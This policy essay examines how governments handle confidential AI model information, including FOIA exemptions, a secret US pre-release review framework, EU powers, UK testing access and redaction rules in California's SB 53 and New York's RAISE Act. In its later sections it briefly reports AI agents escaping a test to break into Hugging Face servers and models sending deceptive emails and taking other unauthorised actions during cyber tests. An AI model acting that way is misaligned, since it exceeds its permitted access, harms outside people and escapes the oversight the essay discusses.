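In the United States, anyone, including a competitor, can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 of the act lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person or company. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Before then, companies generally had to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. Now it is enough that a company customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

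Suppose a rival asks CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, for a report in which Larkfield described its elicitation method. CAISI would normally notify Larkfield, which could object and, if that failed, sue to prevent the release. Exemption 4 would very probably cover the report. It might not cover CAISI's own scores for Larkfield's model, because the exemption applies to information obtained from a company and CAISI produced the scores itself. Courts have protected agency documents that would reveal what a company submitted, but a score alone may not reveal that. If Exemption 4 didn't apply, CAISI would need another exemption to withhold the scores, such as the one for classified information.

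FOIA specifies what agencies may withhold, while a separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes leaks. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under this law. They therefore depend on federal prosecutors to pursue the government's own staff, and a conviction would not make the information secret again. The FOIA exemptions also don't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

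Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing a risk or using their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

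Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, an institution can withhold a document if its release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 has no public-interest test, so it is more protective in this respect.

### The American order of June 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the main American channel for sharing frontier models with the government (Federal Register, 2026). The danger behind the order, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarised it, is that AI models can find unknown software flaws by themselves, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human input. With early access to such a model, the government and the operators of hospitals,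 banks and utilities can find and fix their own flaws before attackers have anything similar.

The order bases coverage on capability alone, with no compute or revenue test. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It does not mention other dangers, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

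Three agencies share responsibility for the design: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They consult the White House and the Commerce Department, which acts through the director of NIST. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST.

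The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can for a federal standard. The order partly addresses developers' uncertainty by letting them ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It also lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

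The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The order does not specify how long before the public these partners get the model. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had pushed for 14.

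The order's only clause on intellectual property makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, and the protection, use and non-disclosure of intellectual property. Limits on use matter because an agency could keep Larkfield's model secret and still exploit it for its own hacking operations. But the order does not define "appropriate", and under its closing provision it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Larkfield would therefore need a signed agreement. As of June, the terms had yet to be negotiated, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise them before opting in.

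Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. On social media, the White House denied conducting any AI model oversight, saying "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted by King & Spalding).

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit over the secrecy by the non-profit Protect Democracy. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 at first returned only for "trusted partners", whom nobody has publicly identified, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June. After seeing the department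 use this power, a company may find it hard to decline a voluntary review.

### The framework agreed in August

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies discussed it at the White House, and those present agreed to it. The administration then declined to publish it. The day before the meeting, a White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

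Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, drew on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing to describe parts of the framework. It covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints. Several parts of the administration share the review. The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it. Such limits would affect how a company uses its unreleased models internally, which many earlier proposals for AI rules ignored.

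A developer asked only for a nearly finished model does not have to reveal how the model changed during training, but reviewers would miss the kind of evidence that Apollo Research hopes to find in earlier versions.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports this exemption. If the reports are right, coverage depends on how a company distributes its model as well as what the model can do, so two models with identical hacking ability could be treated differently. The exemption would also apply to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

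Smaller developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It lets companies that are trying to catch up skip a month's review, but some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people have seen the framework and that the administration has generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations.

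### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In mid-September, the White House science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of them were redacted, apart from the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the narrowing as an agreement with the government.

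On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the government's index of the records, which lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security (Exemption 1), another statute (3), internal deliberation and legal advice (5) |
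| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice (5) |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security (1), another statute (3), confidential commercial information (4) |

The government invoked Exemption 4, which protects companies' secrets, for the messages about trusted partners. It says it derived the list of partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. A customer list is an ordinary trade secret, and a rival could use it to approach the customers. The government did not invoke Exemption 4 for the framework and relied on its own interests instead.

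Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or the remark may have been imprecise. The government said in its letter that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

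### A secret model and a secret rule

Keeping a rule unpublished does little to protect Larkfield's weights or training methods. The government could publish how a developer applies, how long a review lasts and who decides, while keeping every submission confidential. American bank regulators do roughly this, publishing their regulations but keeping examiners' ratings of individual banks secret. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar comparison in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, arguing that people outside a bank need to know how its regulator defines a violation.

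The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A public test of hacking ability could reveal which flaws and methods American intelligence considers important, and a developer who knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. Protect Democracy accepts this and says it is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Some of the seven pages might also reveal sensitive details, such as where agencies keep a model during review. Officials also have a legitimate interest in getting legal advice privately and discussing drafts freely. That interest is a better reason for withholding the draft order from May than for withholding the final framework, which companies are already following.

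Several large developers, the companies the administration regulates most closely, have read the framework. The administration is keeping it from their smaller competitors, the public and, according to Protect Democracy, Congress. The complaint argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies can't know why they were excluded. It adds that outside researchers don't know whether the review tests for the kind of failure that occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

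Groups that seldom agree have raised these objections. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other organisations, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some portions, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates.

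For a national-security review, a redacted version could meet that request. Withholding everything is harder to defend, particularly since the June order already discloses the 30-day limit and the agencies involved.

### What the EU can demand

The European approach gives officials less early access to models but more power to compel answers. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, generally by the time they release the model. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it, not for commercial reasons. That exception could matter for an American company whose model has a classified cyber score.

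The code is voluntary, but the Commission's powers under the AI Act cover every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. If Larkfield reported that its model had completed only 3 of 20 intrusion tasks, the AI Office could ask how many attempts the staff had allowed and what tools they had used. It would not have to rely on an unsupported assurance, as METR had to with OpenAI.

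If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after its scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert. It may appoint outside experts, and the Commission may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In principle, this allows deeper access than developers usually give evaluators voluntarily. Officials can't simply ask for everything, because the request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

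The Commission gained the power to enforce these provisions on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers took effect. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information or refusing access. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. But the AI Office doesn't approve models before they go on sale. Most of its powers concern models on the European market, so it has less power over a model that a developer uses only internally.

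The first weeks of enforcement suggest that the EU can still lag behind Washington. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in September. It had already released the successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September, so ENISA received an older version than those partners had. This was not a test of Article 92, because ENISA doesn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

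### The British institute loses its early access

Britain has no comparable power to demand a model, so its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. The arrangement had worked well for some time. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the institute and CAISI's predecessor tested that model together before its release. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic wrote that deeper access had helped government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

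Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that British officials were concerned and thought the company was aligning itself with the Trump administration. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), they feared that only the US government would review frontier AI.

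Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The reason given was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

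Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it restricts sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The British institute can't check the text to learn whether it lost access because of a standing rule or a one-off request, so it can't predict whether it will lose access again.

Losing a second government tester also weakens the evidence, because a team with different methods may find a capability that the first team missed. The institute had already tested earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models under confidentiality, so protecting companies' secrets is a poor reason to give up this check.

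### Filing at regular intervals

Pre-release reviews assess a model at one point in time. ARI proposes adding ongoing confidential reports that cover models a company uses only internally. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would apply to a developer that has begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because one large run brings the whole company under the rules, a developer would still be covered if it kept its other models below the threshold.

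Each developer would file a report every quarter on how far AI has automated its research. If the automation changed materially between reports, the developer would file again within four business days of discovering the change. ARI adapted these requirements from the reports that listed American companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It focuses on research automation because AI that speeds up AI research could make the other safety rules obsolete between reviews.

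The reports would be based on figures an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute that AI agents use without human direction and the share of their output that a person checks. Developers' estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the agents replaced, could only supplement these figures. Suppose Larkfield's agents used 30 percent of its research compute in spring and 60 percent in summer, while the share of their output that people checked fell from 20 percent to 2 percent. The regulator would learn that oversight was shrinking as automation grew, without learning what Larkfield was researching. If it doubted the figures, it could inspect the underlying records.

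Most of the information in the filings would stay confidential, and FOIA exemptions would protect trade secrets. The public would get an annual report combining the companies' figures, and summaries of only the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but not for a truthful disclosure alone, which would remove one reason to hide bad news.

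The comparison with securities law is weak because a listed company's quarterly reports are public, so investors, journalists and competitors search them for mistakes. Only government staff, and perhaps accredited assessors, would read Larkfield's full filings, so the quality of those readers matters far more. ARI's plan at least has published rules, and it requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, its evaluation results.

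The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, focuses on who should receive such information and would put federal oversight under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, as arguing that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". ARI's blueprint could work under a single authority or several, and it suggests the Commerce Department for much of the work. Both proposals would depart from the June order, under which the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian regulator, but it is used to keeping its reasoning secret, and developers have few ways to contest a decision when they can't see the reasons for it.

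California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

### Leaks, expertise and closeness to the firms

The threat of prosecution may deter officials from selling secrets, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking their computers. The NSA lost control of some of its own hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Other attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack. A frontier model that can break into computers would be at least as attractive a target, and a thief would gain far more from a copy of its weights than from a quarterly filing of percentages.

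Officials without expertise in elicitation may accept a meaningless low score or ask for far more data than they need. CISA, which shares responsibility for the American benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. ARI expects that the government can keep deep expertise, but perhaps not enough staff to examine every developer continuously.

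Even expert testers can create risks. Nolan reports that during cybersecurity tests at the British institute in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, which is a reasonable way to measure their full ability. It disclosed the incident and began building better network controls. A less skilled or more secretive agency might not have noticed or disclosed the actions.

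Confidentiality also makes it hard to notice when officials and companies grow too close. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict their ability to take jobs at the developers they examine. These measures help prevent personal favours, but they don't address how companies influence the rules. In the American programme, a few large developers discussed the framework before anyone else could see it, and the government chose trusted partners from the developers' customer lists. Existing customers therefore had a route to early access that other organisations may have lacked. There may be a good security reason for choosing each partner, but the unsuccessful organisations and the public can't check.

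Officials can also be too hostile. The government that receives Larkfield's secrets may be a large customer, or may be in a dispute with Larkfield over government use of the model. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies for setting limits on the use of their technology. If the rules are secret, a company that waits longer than its competitors for a decision can't show that officials treated it differently.

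## Publishing safety documents with trade secrets removed

Only the officials who receive confidential filings can read them. California's SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety documents, so researchers, journalists and customers can compare what a company promised with what it did. Competitors can read these documents too, so the law lets developers remove trade secrets before publishing them. Each developer decides what to remove and doesn't need an official's approval.

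### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a company-wide safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model.

Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework, meaning a company that meets both the law's compute threshold and its $500 million revenue test, counting affiliates' revenue. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and tests its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards based on the results, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

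A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include this in its system card, the technical report that developers commonly publish with a model.

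The compute threshold also applies to these reports, so a developer does not have to produce one for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is.

SB 53 lists the subjects developers must cover but specifies little about how much detail they must give. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's drafts, shows that an earlier version would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires them to describe only how they "approach" testing.

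### What a developer may remove

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit is not a valid reason. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

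The duty to explain a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", which is a large exception. If Larkfield believes that even naming a type of test would reveal the secret, it can tell readers almost nothing about why the passage is missing.

The stored copy is useful only if someone asks to see it. SB 53 does not require developers to send it to the state, and it gives no office a specific power to demand it. The attorney general could seek it in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need a reason to start one.

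That reason could come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general that they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law. A tester could report that a supposed trade secret was really an embarrassing result, which few other people would know.

### Reports that only the state receives

Large frontier developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They matter because a model used only inside the company needs no public transparency report.

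Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Both kinds of report are wholly exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't use it to request Larkfield's summary with only the trade secrets removed. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents. Because there are so few developers, the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

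Developers also object to these filings because the right to redact applies only to published documents, as Martinez (2025) points out in the *American University Business Law Review*. A developer that licensed information from another company under a non-disclosure agreement could breach the agreement by reporting it. The risk seems modest, since the law asks for summaries and a "short and plain statement" of each incident, and the developer writes both.

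A bigger weakness is that developers have to report so few incidents. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. An intrusion like this can fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

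### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), became law in March and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its redaction clause has nearly the same wording as California's.

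| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Unredacted copy | Developer keeps it for five years | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Trade secrets when officials share reports | Officials must strongly consider the risk | Officials may consider the risk |
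| Power to add requirements | No general power | A new office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting and publication duties |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None specific to frontier AI |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The amendment removed several ways of checking redactions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original act required developers to have an outside audit every year and publish a redacted report, and protected employees who raised safety concerns. The original act also made developers keep their full safety protocol while the model was in use and for five years afterwards, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). If Larkfield redacted a document and sold the model for six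 years, the original act would have required it to keep the full text for eleven years. Under the amended act, it could delete the redacted passages while customers were still using the model.

New York's rulemaking power may matter more than these losses. The act says the new office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Because the right to redact covers only documents a developer publishes, the office could arguably demand the full text. California has given no agency a comparable power.

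### One paragraph, redacted three ways

Suppose Larkfield drafts this invented paragraph for its transparency report:

> Sixty volunteers with no laboratory training spent five days planning how to produce a known pathogen. Thirty used our model with its refusals switched off, and thirty used only a search engine. Experts scored each plan out of 40 without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 14.2 with the model and 11.8 without it, with a standard deviation of 6 in each group. This gain of 2.4 points is below our threshold of 5. To bring out the model's full ability, we used a program that split the work into 12 stages and retried each failed stage up to eight times. The model helped most with choosing equipment.

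In a narrow redaction, Larkfield keeps the first five sentences and changes the last two:

> To bring out the model's full ability, we used a program that ████████. The model helped most with ████████.
>
> *Removed: the design of a testing program (trade secret) and one stage of production (public safety).*

A reader of this version can check Larkfield's reasoning and find a serious weakness in it. The model raised the average score by 2.4 points, but with only 30 people in each group, that estimate is imprecise:

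standard error = 6 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 1.55

95 percent range ≈ 2.4 ± 3.1, or −0.7 to 5.5

The range extends beyond 5, so the test has not ruled out a gain above the threshold. Larkfield should have recruited more people or stated its conclusion less firmly. The reader still can't judge whether the hidden program brought out the model's full ability. If it didn't, the true gain could be larger than the test measured.

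In a broad redaction, Larkfield treats the design and the results as trade secrets:

> ████ volunteers with no laboratory training spent ████ planning ████████. ████████████████. Our threshold is ████████, so the model does not reach it. ████████████████.
>
> *Removed: test design, results and elicitation method (trade secrets).*

The reader learns that Larkfield ran a test on people and reached a favourable conclusion, but has no means of checking it. The paragraph still has some use, because a reader can ask why Larkfield stopped testing on people if the next report no longer mentions volunteers. Larkfield has also committed itself to a statement, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

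In a complete redaction, only the explanation survives:

> ████████████████████████████████
>
> *Removed: one paragraph on biological risk (trade secrets and public safety).*

Now the reader can't even tell whether the model passed. Larkfield would have trouble defending this version, because the law requires a summary of the results and it is hard to see why the company would need to hide the fact that the model passed. But someone would have to challenge the redaction in court.

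Larkfield has a simpler option, which is to write less. It could publish only "We tested the model for biological risk and found that it does not reach our threshold," which tells the reader slightly less than the broad redaction does. Because nothing is redacted, Larkfield would have no duty to justify the omission or keep the missing details. SB 53 requires a summary but doesn't specify how detailed it must be, so leaving information out is safer for a developer than redacting it. A count of redactions would therefore understate how much developers withhold.

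### Hattingh's objections and the enacted laws

Hattingh criticised the rules on redaction in an article published in September 2025, two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. The article covered draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, so some of its details no longer apply.

Hattingh's main objection is that a developer can lawfully hide facts that matter for safety. Testing procedures can be trade secrets, but readers need them to judge a safety claim. Where secrecy conflicted with this need, the bills always favoured secrecy. The enacted laws in California and New York still do, because neither contains an exception for information the public badly needs. In the example, Larkfield's elicitation program may well be a genuine trade secret, and Larkfield can lawfully hide it even though knowing about it could change how readers interpret the score.

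The second objection is that developers can redact information on the basis of doubtful trade secret claims. Companies can usually argue that a piece of information is a trade secret, and often only a court can settle the question. If nobody contests the claim, the developer's opinion prevails. Hattingh described the drafts as letting developers redact whatever they considered necessary. The enacted laws allow redactions that "are necessary", a standard a court can test. The attorney general could argue that a heavily redacted report is not the "compliant document" the law requires, or that a false justification is a misleading statement. But neither law sets out a procedure for contesting a redaction without a lawsuit.

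New York's final law is weaker than the draft on access to unredacted documents. Hattingh noted that officials in every state except California could request the unredacted version. New York's amended act no longer gives its officials that right, though the new office could partly restore it by regulation. The final law also omits the audits, which Hattingh considered the most promising check. California had dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030 before SB 53 passed, while Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement.

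Hattingh's last objection is that a law that always lets developers withhold trade secrets, however great the danger, could make a stricter law harder to defend later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and a company has a better claim for compensation if it could reasonably expect the government to leave its secrets alone. Such a law encourages that expectation. The enacted laws don't remove this concern, but it applies less to New York's because developers there know from the start that officials may add publication requirements.

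### The case for trusting developers

Some in the industry think even the duty to explain redactions goes too far. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues that it would be more effective not to require developers to disclose trade secrets or cybersecurity information at all. Larkfield would then have no redactions to justify. But readers would also not be told that something was missing, so they might not know to ask about it.

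Developers have better arguments for deference. They know which details a rival could use, and an official may not. Also, if an official wrongly allows a redaction, the state can order publication later, but nobody can make disclosed information secret again. This is a good reason to let the developer decide first, but a weaker reason to make that decision final, particularly when people are already using the model.

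AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a legislature had prescribed the contents of a biological-risk test in 2025, it might have locked in a poor one. SB 53 lets developers design their own tests and requires them to describe what they did.

The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles follow what it calls an ethos of "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom set up the working group that wrote the report after he vetoed SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led it. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, added the publication requirements to SB 53 in July 2025. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described them as building on the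 report's approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning more fully. Lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies choose their safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those choices. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say.

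This is a sensible division of labour, but the redaction rules rely much more on trust than on verification. Readers can't check what has been redacted, and no California official has the job of reading the unredacted text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that "mere transparency is insufficient" when several companies already say that their models may pose greater biological risks. Hattingh's criticism is narrower and would apply even if a legislature wanted only transparency. Hattingh also observes that the California report itself treats the tobacco industry's secrecy as a failure that should not be repeated.

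### Two remedies

Hattingh proposes a limit on what developers may hide and a procedure for enforcing it.

Under the limit, a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact on other grounds, such as public safety. The law could also list specific items, for example by always protecting model weights and always requiring developers to describe a testing technique in enough detail for readers to assess it.

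The limit would rule out both the broad and the complete redaction of Larkfield's paragraph. Larkfield could still hide which production stage the model helped with most, since revealing it might help an attacker. The elicitation program would be the difficult case. Larkfield might have to disclose that the program divided the work into stages and retried failures, while keeping its code and prompts secret. A rival would learn something from this, but much less than it would need to copy the program.

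Similar limits already exist. Hattingh points to a California statute that denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and to Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks, which can require disclosure of safety information even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law on AI liability would shield developers from some claims if they published information about their products, and would let them redact trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to safety.

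The developer would send its redactions and its reasons for them to the attorney general, who would compare them with the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public. It would then publish a revised document. A legislature could make these reviews compulsory or optional, or give them to an independent body.

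The number of documents should be manageable. If ten developers each released six models a year, officials would receive 60 transparency reports and a handful of frameworks. Qualified reviewers would be harder to find, since they have to understand elicitation well enough to recognise an exaggerated claim. Slow reviews would also be a problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a three-month review would have ended after the successor came out. To avoid such delays, the state could let developers publish the redacted version on time and correct it later.

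Hattingh considers the limit more important, partly because developers would know from the beginning what to expect. But the limit would have little effect alone, because developers would apply it to their own documents and already have a strong incentive to decide that a secret isn't essential. Neither remedy would stop a developer from writing a shorter summary, so a legislature would also have to specify what a summary must contain, such as sample sizes, results and the type of elicitation.

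### Secrecy claims in chemical and fracking disclosure

Other industries have had to publish safety information for much longer, and researchers have counted how often companies claim secrecy. In hydraulic fracturing, companies pump fluid underground to crack rock and release oil or gas. Many American states require them to disclose the fluid's ingredients, usually on forms posted to the website FracFocus. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed tens of thousands of forms filed between 2011 and early 2013. Companies had withheld about 11 percent of the ingredient entries as confidential, but more than 70 percent of the forms had at least one entry withheld. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, found that companies had withheld about 16.5 percent of entries on forms filed up to April 2015.

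These figures measure how often companies claimed secrecy. There is less evidence on how often they were entitled to it. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals contained some confidentiality claim. The EPA had the staff to challenge only a few filings a year, and companies usually withdrew the claims it challenged. This suggests that some claims were weak, but the EPA presumably challenged the most doubtful ones, so we can't infer what share of all claims would have failed.

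Congress tightened the system in 2016. Companies must now justify most claims when they file them, and the EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the rest. Hattingh notes that federal law on hazardous chemicals also lets the public petition for a challenge to a claim. Hattingh's procedure would therefore not be new to American regulation.

How officials ask for information affects how much companies withhold. Konschnik and Dayalu found that the rate of withholding fell to about a quarter when companies listed a fluid's ingredients together, without saying which commercial product each one came from. Readers still learned what went into the ground, but rivals could not easily work out a supplier's recipe. AI developers could similarly list all the elicitation techniques they used across a set of tests without revealing which worked best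 on which test.

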